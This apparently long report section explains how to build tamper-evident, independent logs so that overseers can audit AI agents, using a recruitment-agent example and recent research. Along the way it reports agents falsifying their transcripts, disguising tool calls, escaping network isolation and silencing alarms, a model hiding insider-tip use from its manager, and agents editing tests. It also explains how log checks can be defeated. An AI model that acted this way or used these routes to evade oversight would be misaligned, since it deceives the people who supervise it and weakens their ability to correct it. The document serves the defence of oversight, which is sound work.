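*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a framework for animal deception that separates conditioned from strategic behaviour. A dog may whine by the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has previously got it into the garden. If it never stops doing this, that suggests conditioning. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it relies on a belief about how the opponent will react, and the player would act differently if that belief changed.

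This suggests an experiment in which a developer tells an agent in some runs that a scorer will read its log, and in others that nobody will, then compares its behavior. A difference between the runs would be some evidence of strategy, although training could also have taught the agent to react to such statements. The July agents resembled the poker player more than the dog, in that they looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected a check that OpenAI had never set up.

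An agent's own words are weaker evidence of intention. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip while under pressure to make money. When it later had to report to its manager, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip. This reads like a statement of intention, but the model generated the reasoning just as it generated the report.

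Intention would matter most when a company adds a new safeguard. An agent with a goal might notice the safeguard and look for a way around it in the same run, whereas a habit produced by selection normally changes only with further training. But further selection can also defeat a safeguard. When Ofria randomised the inputs to his test, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

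A provider might still argue that companies should reserve their most expensive safeguards, such as independent records, for goal-directed systems that might actively work against them. These records take money to build and often collect more personal data. On this view, ordinary testing can find most faults and unwanted behaviour, and a fault does not adapt to get around a repair.

The argument is persuasive for the scoring program, but it doesn't work as a general rule. Volkswagen's software had no goals of its own, yet CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists affected cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen itself did have a goal, so an overseer must consider the provider's aims as well as the system's, and under Article 12 the provider designs the logging function.

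Goals are also hard to establish in advance. A provider can check within a day which files its agent may write to and whether the agent's training rewarded anything that appears in the log. Finding out what the agent intends would take much longer, and the provider might have to repeat the work when it replaced the model.

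## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have developed ways to make a log tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect a later change to an entry, though the methods do not prevent it. They work the same way whether an agent, a manager or an intruder made the change, so a provider can use them on its agent's log without first establishing what the agent intends.

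### A hash chain over four entries

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, always produces a 32-byte hash. Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) explains that the function must be easy to compute, but finding two different inputs with the same hash must be infeasible. Changing one character of an entry therefore gives it a different hash, and anyone who kept the old hash can detect the change by hashing the entry again and comparing the two.

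A company can give an outsider the hash of a log entry without showing the entry itself, but the entry stays private only if its contents are hard to guess. If the company hashed only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the outsider could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

Haber and Stornetta wanted to prove when somebody had created a digital document. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it difficult to remove or insert a page unnoticed. In their scheme, a time-stamping service includes information from each certificate in the next one, so nobody can insert a certificate between them afterward. A hash chain does the same for a log by including the previous entry's hash in each entry.

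Suppose the harness copies the mail server's delivery entry into its own log, so that all four entries about applicant 4417 form one chain. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read application 4417 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Score: 41 | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | Send rejection email | b09a | 52f4 |
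| 4 | Email delivered | 52f4 | e3d7 |

Suppose the rejection said the company wanted someone at the start of their career. After the complaint, a manager deletes that sentence from the text in entry 3. Applicant 4417 still has the original email, but the company could point to its log and claim the applicant added the sentence.

The edit changes the hash of entry 3 from 52f4 to, say, 91ab. Entry 4 still contains 52f4, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. To remove the mismatch, the manager would have to put 91ab into entry 4. That would change the hash of entry 4, so the manager would have to update every later entry in the same way.

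*Agent Flight Recorder* tested a hash chain by editing a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The chain exposed the edit at nine of them, but not at the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

In these tests, the attacker did not change the later hashes. A manager who understood the chain would recompute them, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second for a log of this size. The new chain would contain no mismatches, so a hash chain on its own detects an edit only if the editor is careless or cannot change the later entries.

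### Signatures and stolen keys

A digital signature makes it harder to replace the chain. The signer signs with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so a signature on the latest hash covers the whole log. A manager without the private key could still recompute the hashes but could not produce a valid signature for the result.

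The reader has to obtain the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise, the manager could alter the log, sign it with a new private key and attach the matching public key. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype log for AI decisions whose verifier never accepts a key merely because it came with the signature.

A signature also depends on the private key staying secret, because anyone who has the key can sign a false history that looks as authentic as the true one. If the harness signs its entries while the agent works, the key may well be on the same machine, where an agent that can read files could find it.

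Forward security limits the damage from a stolen key by protecting the entries that already exist. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log that replaces its key after every entry:

1. Before the log begins, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine computes the next hash in the chain and uses the current key to produce an authentication tag for it.
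3. It then hashes the key to obtain the next one and erases the old key.

Anyone who has the current key can compute the next one, but can't feasibly compute the previous one from it. Suppose the harness writes entry 3 and replaces its key, and an intruder then steals the new key. The intruder can forge a tag for entry 4 but not for entries 1 to 3. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute all the later keys and check every tag.

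*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) generalised this idea. It formally defined forward security for several cryptographic tools and applied the results to audit logs.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who controls the logging machine can make it write anything. The intruder can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine will discover this only when it next receives the log. If the two machines have a fast, constant connection, the design is unnecessary, because the logging machine can send each entry away as soon as it exists. Schneier and Kelsey had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which were often offline. The haulage company's server is presumably online all day, so sending entries elsewhere may be simpler.

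Forward security would help against an agent that gained access to its logging software halfway through a run, because the earlier entries would remain protected. It would do little against an agent that could influence the harness from the first entry. It also wouldn't stop a company that kept a copy of the starting key from rewriting the log, because the company could recompute every later key.

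### Proving that an entry is in the log

Checking one entry in a long hash chain can take a lot of data. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a classic hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen entry belongs to a log of 80 million entries, while the paper's prototype needs 3 KB.

The prototype uses a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. For the recruitment log, the software would first hash each of the four entries, then work upwards:

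- the hashes of entries 1 and 2 together give hash A;
- the hashes of entries 3 and 4 together give hash B;
- hashes A and B together give the root.

Suppose an investigator has the root and wants to know whether entry 3 was in the log. The company supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and hash A. The investigator hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get B, and combines A with B. If the result matches the root, the log contained entry 3 exactly as the company supplied it.

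This proof takes two hashes, and doubling the number of entries adds only one more. A log of one million entries needs about 20, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a system for AI agents, reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries. That is 14 hashes, which fits the same arithmetic.

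The short proof also helps with privacy. The haulage company could prove that its entries about applicant 4417 were in the log without showing the investigator anything about the other 599 applicants. But this would not prove that the company had handed over every entry about applicant 4417. Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that search results can come with proof that they include every matching entry.

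The extended tree also lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This could help a company that must erase personal data early but keep the rest of the log.

Two roots from different dates could each belong to a valid tree, but the two trees could record different histories. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the logging machine supplies a small set of hashes from which an auditor can recompute both roots. If both results match the original roots, the newer log contains everything in the older one, unchanged and in the same order.

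### Who holds the checkpoint?

All these checks need something fixed to compare the log against. A checkpoint is a record of the latest root, or the last hash in a chain, at a particular moment. If the haulage company holds the log, the private key and every checkpoint, it can delete the sentence from entry 3, rebuild the tree, sign the new root with that key and replace the checkpoints. An investigator would then find a valid signature and no mismatches.

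Haber and Stornetta recognized that someone working with their time-stamping service could still cheat by preparing a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust "the most suspicious challenger". Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the general principle that proving a document existed before a given moment requires an event that is based on the document and that other people can observe.

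Sending the root to an outsider is such an event. Suppose the haulage company emails its root to an outside auditor every evening. If six months later a manager edits entry 3, that day's root will no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor stores only 32 bytes a day and never sees an application.

Haber and Stornetta proposed a similar routine, in which a company hashes each day's documents into a list and has the list time-stamped. They argued that it works well when nobody has a reason to alter a document until long after its creation. The haulage company fits that condition, because nobody there knew on the evening of the rejection that applicant 4417 would complain. But an agent may have a reason to falsify its log from the start. The agents in the July incident expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so some of them produced false entries during the run itself, before an evening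 checkpoint could have locked any entries in place.

More frequent checkpoints leave less time for undetected editing. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. With one checkpoint per 100 entries and one entry per second, an intruder has at most 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before a checkpoint covers it. The projected cost per 100,000 entries is $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on it. The recruitment agent would write at most 2,400 entries for its 600 applicants, which would cost less than six cents on the cheaper network.

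A public blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on whom to trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* says that a company and an auditor who have agreed may do better with an ordinary time-stamping service. With either method, the checkpoint contains no log entries, so if the company loses the log, the checkpoint proves only that a log once existed.

Someone also has to compare the log with its published checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach note that an operator can tamper with an entry undetected if it knows nobody will audit that entry. The operator might also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person. In the tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, neither the hash chain nor the tree ever detected such a fork, because both versions were internally consistent. Comparing them with the published checkpoints detected it every time. In Crosby and Wallach's design,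 auditors exchange the checkpoints they receive, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

The holder's interests therefore matter as much as its independence from the agent. If the provider hosted the log and sent its checkpoints to the haulage company, each could catch the other tampering in a dispute over whose fault the rejection was. But if applicant 4417 brought a claim against both companies, they might both prefer the edited version of entry 3.

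### When is an entry saved?

Tamper-evidence protects an entry only once it is in permanent storage. When a program saves data to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory first and writes it to disk later. Suppose the harness sends the rejection and the power fails before entry 3 reaches the disk. Applicant 4417 then has an email that the log doesn't record. When the harness restarts, it links its next entry to entry 2, so the chain looks unbroken.

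Beshane's prototype makes this risk explicit. It records the decisions of a program that checks whether an AI request complies with a policy, and gives the caller a signed receipt for each record. The receipt states whether the record had reached the disk, as far as the operating system could tell. Beshane measured the cost on a single Apple computer with four parallel workers:

| When the prototype replies | Median time per request | Requests per second | Receipt |
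|---|---|---|---|
| After the decision, without a record | 0.9 microseconds | About 1.7 million | None |
| After passing the record to the operating system | 142 microseconds | About 27,200 | Signed, but marks the record as not durable |
| After the disk confirms the record | 16 milliseconds | About 240 | Signed, and marks the record as durable |

The prototype was more than 100 times slower when it waited for the disk to save an entry than when it passed the entry on and continued. This could be a serious problem for a busy online service, but it would hardly matter for the recruitment agent. At 240 entries per second, the agent's 2,400 entries would take about ten seconds, while scoring applicant 4417 alone took seven. A provider of such an agent would have little excuse for treating an entry as saved while it existed only in memory.

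The prototype also stops if it fails to write a record, since continuing would leave a gap. The framework by AlSayyad and colleagues instead lets the agent keep working when logging fails. Stopping protects the record better, but a full disk could halt recruitment for a morning.

The cryptography takes less time than writing to disk. *Agent Flight Recorder* takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Zhang reports a median of under 1.3 milliseconds per action for a system that also checks permissions and can hold an action for human approval. The developers measured their own prototypes, so these figures are only a rough guide. Beshane redesigned the prototype after an earlier version's software failed to reproduce its published performance.

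The developers also describe what their systems don't protect against. Zhang's log resists tampering by an agent without administrator rights, but an owner with those rights can stop the logging software and rebuild the whole tree. Without an outside witness, a dishonest signer of Beshane's log can suppress recent records, show different histories to different people or restore an older copy, though a caller who kept a receipt can at least demand the matching record. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal, because the recorder can't capture actions that don't pass through it.

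### Same records, different worlds

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no protection of the agent's own log can solve the problem of missing entries. The proof concerns claims about a whole set of actions, such as "a recruiter approved every rejection that the agent sent on Monday". Someone who checks this claim against the records can find it supported, contradicted or undecidable.

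Zhao's model makes the following assumptions:

- The audited party consists of the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail server that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
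- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval really came from the account's holder.

A "world" in this model is one possible history of the period, including its records. A checking method is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

Zhao's example has three actions, which here could be rejection emails a, b and c. A recruiter approved a and b but not c. The agent either never sent c, or sent it and left it out of the log:

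| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails that a recruiter approved | a, b | a, b |
| Entries in the agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Entries in the mail server's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

The agent's log contains the same two entries in both worlds, so an investigator who reads only that log and applies a fixed method must reach the same verdict in both. The claim is true in World 1 and false in World 2, so neither "supported" nor "contradicted" would be correct in both, and the only sound verdict is "undecidable". This is a case of Zhao's lemma, which holds that no sound method can decide a claim from a set of records if two worlds contain those same records but the claim is true in only one of them.

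This reasoning resembles Janssen's argument about two mornings with identical logs, but here the log is missing a whole entry rather than just a fact about an entry.

### Why stronger protection does not help

Zhao draws a corollary about coverage from the lemma. Suppose that, whatever happened on Monday, the agent could have sent one more unapproved rejection without changing any independent record that the investigator reads. Then a sound method can never return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, then in another possible world the agent sent the extra email and left it out of the log, and the investigator would read the same records. The method would return "supported" there too, even though the claim would be false.

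Another corollary is that, under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries still cannot justify "supported", because they protect the log's integrity but don't show that it is complete. In both worlds, the harness hashes entries a and b, signs the same final hash and sends the auditor the same checkpoint. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the harness never gives email c a number. Six months later, every check succeeds in both worlds.

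These results are mathematical, and Zhao has not tested the proposed method of checking claims on real records. The results agree with Hearsay, an experiment Zhao cites, in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

A careless omission may leave a clue. If the mail server numbers its messages and the agent's log jumps from 88213 to 88215, an investigator might ask about 88214. But someone else at the company may have sent that message, and if the agent sent email c after the last rejection in its log, there would be no gap in the numbers.

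### One violation can refute the claim

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the mail server shows that the agent sent email c, and a separate approval system, whose log is complete for the period, shows no approval for it. Zhao proves that "contradicted" is then the correct verdict in every possible history consistent with these records, even if the agent's log is missing or nobody can reconstruct the other rejections.

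The approval log must be complete because the violation is the absence of an approval. If the company had lost part of the log, the approval might have been in that part. The investigator also has to know that the agent sent email c, which the mail server's entry may not show if recruiters use the same email account.

In Zhao's model, the agent's own log can also be evidence of a violation. If it contains an entry for email c, the investigator can believe the entry, because the audited party in the model never invents actions. That assumption is often reasonable, since few companies would fabricate evidence against themselves, but it does not hold for every agent, as the disguised tool calls in the July incident show.

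The corollaries would still hold without this assumption, because dropping it only adds worlds in which the claim could be false. Refuting the claim would be harder, because the investigator would need an independent record of email c, not just the agent's entry. If the mail server could also make mistakes, even a refutation would no longer be certain.

The result also depends on who is being audited. If an investigator suspects only the recruitment agent, and the agent can act only through a separate program like Zhang's, that program's log is an independent record. If the investigator also suspects the haulage company, which has administrator's rights over the program, then an audited party writes the log. A provider could truthfully call the log independent of the agent, but that would give applicant 4417 no reason to treat it as independent of the company.

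The lemma's consequences are easy to overlook when a seller offers signed logs as proof that an agent obeyed its rules, even if the lemma, like Janssen's criterion, is nearly true by definition. Zhao's results show that such a seller needs to name a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes, but they don't show that every such record is enough. If the agent could also send rejections through a web form that bypassed the mail server, the server's log would have the same gap as the agent's.

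A more serious objection is that overseers rarely need certainty. Zhao's definition of soundness allows no errors, but an auditor may accept a small chance of one. If a harness had logged thousands of test emails without missing any, an investigator could reasonably believe that it had logged Monday's rejections too. Such tests are good evidence against random faults in a harness that the agent cannot influence. They are much weaker evidence if the agent can detect a test, or if its provider trained it on the log's contents, because training might then have rewarded it for keeping its worst actions out of the log.

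## What would independent logging require?

The mail server's entry for applicant 4417 is an independent record partly by luck. The haulage company runs the server to deliver email, and it happens to keep a log. A company that wanted to create such a record deliberately would have to make sure that it covers the right actions and that nobody with a motive to change it can.

### A writer that the system does not control

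A second log adds little if the harness controls what goes into it. For example, if the harness sent copies of its entries to another company, the copies would have the same omissions.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness's own log protection by adding a hash chain to aider, a harness for agents that write software, and then making aider record its runs falsely. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 records, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them. A ledger kept by a separate program outside the harness flagged all 28.

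Harnesses also lose entries when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor its refusal. It refused replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had the ledger. Of the 365 unaltered harness records they compared with the ledger, only 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

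Few developers currently provide a second, independent writer for the log. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log.

### A point that every relevant action must pass

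A second, independent logger can record only what reaches it. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for a design that checks every attempted access at the moment of use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies this principle to agents by having a gateway decide whether to allow each tool call as the agent makes it, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and trusting it from then on. The gateway can also log every call, including the ones it refuses.

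The relevant actions depend on the claim being checked. If the haulage company claims that a recruiter approved every rejection, its mail server could record the rejections sent by email. But the agent might also be able to mark an applicant as "unsuccessful" on a recruitment website, which then notifies the applicant itself. The company would have to record changes on that website as well, or remove the agent's permission to make them. Zhao recommends that official guidance call for each deployment to have a named second writer for every class of consequential action. This list would at least show the company which routes lack a second writer.

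An agent might still find a route that nobody listed. Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a closed network for 84 of their runs. The network's only exit was the recording program, and no connection got out any other way. Those runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and the agents had little reason to look for another exit. In July, the OpenAI agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. A company that relies on a single exit should therefore attack it regularly, but it can never be completely certain that nothing bypassed the recorder.

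*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when several agents share the work, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. A recorder at the exit is enough to show what left the company, but an investigator who wants to know which agent overlooked the payroll job on page two also needs the messages between the agents.

### Requests, replies and effects

The ledger in *Hearsay* has two parts. The model side contains every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. The environment side lists every program that starts and every file that changes.

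Dai and colleagues showed why both sides are necessary by building a harness that gave its own model false test results. In 14 runs, a small added program changed any failing software test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The model side of the ledger also contained the false results, because the harness had sent them to the model, and they misled an AI model that examined that side. But the environment side had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes revealed the tampering in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, and produced no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

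In the recruitment case, suppose a faulty harness sent the model only the first page of the application but logged that it had sent two. The model side of a ledger would show that the model received one page, which might explain why it found no payroll experience. The mail server could not reveal that fault, but it could reveal that a rejection never went out after the harness had reported to the model that it had.

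The most important limit of such a ledger is that it records what an agent said, not whether it was true. If the model gave a false reason for the score of 41, the harness's log and the ledger would contain the same false sentence, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Records of actions are limited too, because a rejection email looks the same whether the reason behind it was lawful or not. *Loss of oversight* describes monitoring that covers only actions as a "floor for oversight", adequate where harmful actions are obviously incriminating.

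Recording full requests also means storing 600 people's applications in a second place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (Article 5(1)(c) and (e)). The AI Act's retention duties don't cover a separate ledger, so a company could not easily claim a legal obligation to keep one. It would more likely have to rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR and weigh them against the applicants' interests. Once applicant 4417 complains, the exception to the right of erasure for legal claims (Article 17(3)(e)) probably justifies keeping that person's entries, but it is a weaker argument for keeping everyone else's indefinitely.

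Zhao suggests that the second record hold only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention. A ledger used to check whether a recruiter approved every rejection needs the time, the application number, the recipient and a hash of the email, but not the applicant's employment history. The company should mix a random secret value into each hash so that nobody can recover a standard rejection text by guessing. An inquiry into the score may require the exact text that the model received. A company could encrypt those entries and delete them sooner, but they might then be gone by the time someone complains.

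If the model supplier stores the requests instead, it accumulates such data from many customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for logging agents' activity, discusses the implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

Providers may object that the requests reveal trade secrets, such as the model's instructions for scoring an application. The objection is fair if the haulage company can read the ledger freely. One solution is to encrypt the entries with a key held by an outside auditor, who opens them only in a dispute. The objection is weaker when an authority reads the ledger, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets they obtain.

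### Keys and storage out of reach

The agent and its harness must have no permissions over the ledger's signing keys, stored entries or settings. Otherwise a program that can falsify one record can falsify the other to match.

Independent logging is feasible in practice. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tested whether pressure leads coding agents to cheat, recorded every action outside the container in which the agents worked. The agents could break the rules, for example by editing a test file, but they couldn't change the record of it. The paper concludes that an agent's own report is a weak safeguard.

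Where a company keeps the record may also affect how an agent behaves. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from a standard result in the economics of law enforcement: a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a violation is worth 10 points to an agent in training, and the provider audits one run in 100. If every audit finds the evidence, any penalty above 1,000 points deters the violation. If the agent can hide the evidence nine times out of ten, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points. If it can always hide the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

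In their model, rare audits can deter every type of agent as long as evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the provider will audit. More auditing also makes the remaining violations better hidden. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the July incident, similarly concludes that a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. A company that announces strict audits but leaves the log where the agent can edit it may therefore make the log less reliable.

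These are mathematical models of incentives. Nordqvist (2026) emphasises in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction, not proof that deployed agents behave this way. The result also assumes that the provider can build strong penalties into the agent's objective. If the provider never used audit findings in training, the haulage company could audit its recruitment agent every day without deterring anything. Where evidence can disappear, Gans and Holden suggest reducing the gain from a violation, for instance by giving an agent credit for stopping. That might have helped with the July tests, since agents could not pass many of them by the permitted route.

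### Comparing the two records in both directions

Somebody also has to compare the ledger with the harness's log, and careful reading turns out to be a poor method. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, then took 115 of the resulting records and changed one item in a copy of each. They removed an item, rewrote it or invented a new one. AI models and people then judged each record without seeing its counterpart:

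| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The models identified what had gone wrong in the agent's task in 74–91% of runs, but each overestimated the share of its evidence that came from anything beyond the agent's own words, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. An overseer who asks an AI model whether a log is reliable may therefore get a confident answer supported by little independent evidence.

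A simple program does better if it has a ledger. It splits the ledger and the harness's log into items and looks for each record's items in the other. The harness left out any item that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or changed any item that appears only in the log. Both searches are needed because, for example, a search for deliveries missing from the recruitment log would never expose an invented entry in which a recruiter approves the rejection.

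The first full test used runs driven by a second model, and the program found 109 of 115 alterations. It also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, mainly because the harness never sends a run's final tool output back to the model. Adding more exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers had written some of those exemptions after reading the records, so they fixed all the rules in advance for 84 runs with a third model. The program found 64 of 66 alterations in that test, and the search for invented items flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

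In a more demanding test, the researchers gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false items that the program would miss. Its newly written text never passed, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record did, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. The recruitment agent's harness could do the same by copying a real approval to a second email. The researchers changed one line so that each ledger item could match only one log item, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

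The evidence for a second writer is strong for short programming tasks, but the researchers were the only operator and have not shown that the rules would work as well for agents that run for weeks. The ledger also has gaps, because the search for invented items does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, and the environment side records a program's exit code but not the content of its output.

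Storage, code and delay are smaller obstacles than one might expect. In a later set of runs, the ledger had to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although the storage method used took 2.78 times as much. The core mechanism takes about 230 lines of code built from standard parts, plus 15 to 26 lines of rules for each log format. Beshane's measurements suggest that the delay from saving each entry to disk is negligible for the recruitment agent.

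Investigating what the entries mean takes far more computation than the comparison. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit during its July investigation, from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million. A company could run the comparison every night and investigate only the cases it flags.

### An alarm when recording stops

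If the mail server's log contains no rejections after 09:00, the agent may have sent none, or the logging may have failed. An investigator who reads the log six months later may not be able to tell which. The recorder should therefore send a numbered signal at regular intervals, even when nothing happens. A separate machine should alert a person if a signal is late.

The alert should come from the machine that receives the signals, because an agent like those in OpenAI's October incidents can silence an alarm that depends on the monitored software sending a warning. If the receiving machine raises the alarm when signals stop arriving, cutting the connection triggers it.

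A recorder can also keep sending signals after it has stopped capturing events. To catch this, the haulage company could send a dummy rejection every hour and check that it appears in both records. It could also plant a decoy, such as a false password for the ledger, and raise an alarm if anything tries to use it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* quotes an argument by Gans that the mere possibility of such decoys may make agents more cautious.

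The right response to an alarm depends on what the system does. The recruitment agent should stop, because a rejection email can wait until the recorder works again. An AI system that helps dispatch ambulances is also high-risk under the Act, but stopping it could do more harm than a gap in its log. It would be better for that system to keep running, mark the start and end of the gap, and tell a supervisor.

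### Approving the exact email

An approval is useful evidence only if it identifies what the person approved. Suppose a recruiter approves the rejection of applicant 4417, and the agent then adds a sentence saying the company wanted someone at the start of their career. A log entry reading "recruiter approved rejection" would still look correct.

The company can prevent this by including the recipient's address and a hash of the exact text in the approval. The approval system stores both, and the mail server releases an email only if its address and hash match the stored ones. The added sentence would change the hash, so the server would hold the email.

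Zhao uses an invented firm, whose agent summarises documents and emails them, to show how such approvals work as evidence. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Under its policy, each external email with an attachment needs a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve that permission beforehand. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each keep records for March.

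The three records agree for one email, which met the policy. A user approved it at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered a file with the same hash to the same recipient.

Another email went to a press address after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the permission server has no matching entry. The chat window is part of the agent's own software, so the only evidence of the confirmation comes from the party being audited. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim for March.

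The agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. The mail gateway, however, shows four from the agent's account, and the permission server has no entry for the fourth. It may seem obvious that the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. Zhao nevertheless considers the verdict on this email undecidable, because three explanations fit the records:

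- the agent sent the email by a route that its log does not cover;
- the agent sent it in the usual way, but the log lost the entry;
- a person sent it from the same account.

The first two would violate the policy, but the third would not, because the policy claim concerns only emails sent by the agent. The signatures cannot settle the question, because they cover only the three logged emails. The gateway could settle it if it recorded which program connected to send the email. A simpler precaution would be to give the agent an account that no person can use.

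Zhao warns that approving actions one at a time may encourage people to accept whatever the system proposes, and would let one approval cover a defined batch. At the haulage company, a recruiter could then approve 20 named rejections together, and the mail server could still check each one.

### Independent of whom?

The haulage company's mail server is independent of the agent and its provider, but the company controls it. Whether that is good enough depends on who might want to change the record. The company already accepts this reasoning for its lorries, whose tachographs record driving times in a form that neither the driver nor the company is supposed to be able to alter.

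| Claim | Who might distort the record | A suitable second writer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent no rejection without approval (the company's own check) | The agent or its harness | The company's mail server and approval system |
| The company changed the rejection threshold from 50 to 60 (the provider, in a dispute with the company) | The company or the provider | A third party, or each side with its own copy |
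| The rejection email said that the company wanted someone at the start of their career (applicant 4417) | The company, perhaps with the provider's help | The applicant's email service |
| The model that scored the application was the one the provider had assessed (an authority) | The provider | The model's supplier, if it is a separate company |

If a company honestly wants to know what its agent did, the log only needs to be independent of the system. For claims against the company, the log also needs to be one that the company cannot rewrite, and for claims about the product, one that the provider cannot rewrite. An authority that suspects both the company and the provider would need a log written by someone outside both businesses.

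Model suppliers may already hold such a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte. They could not have changed the supplier's copies, so the match is good evidence that they had not rewritten the ledger's records of those calls. They acknowledge that the ledger remains under its operator's control when a supplier keeps no copies.

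The reader of the records should be independent too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by the independence of the auditor, the technology and the evidence. In its example, a company uses an AI agent to check invoices, and its internal auditors check that agent with another from the same model family. Anyone who administers the machine could rewrite the logs unnoticed, and the shared technology gives the two agents a way to coordinate. The paper recommends an outside firm, a model from a different supplier, conventional software for rules that need no judgement, and a tamper-evident log. The example is hypothetical, but the concern is practical, since METR has used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of other GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

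Agents on personal devices are harder to cover because, as Zhang points out, no company controls a central log and the user is also the overseer. Zhang's software doesn't protect the record from such an owner. Running it in a protected part of the processor and sharing its checkpoints with outsiders is an idea Zhang leaves to future work.

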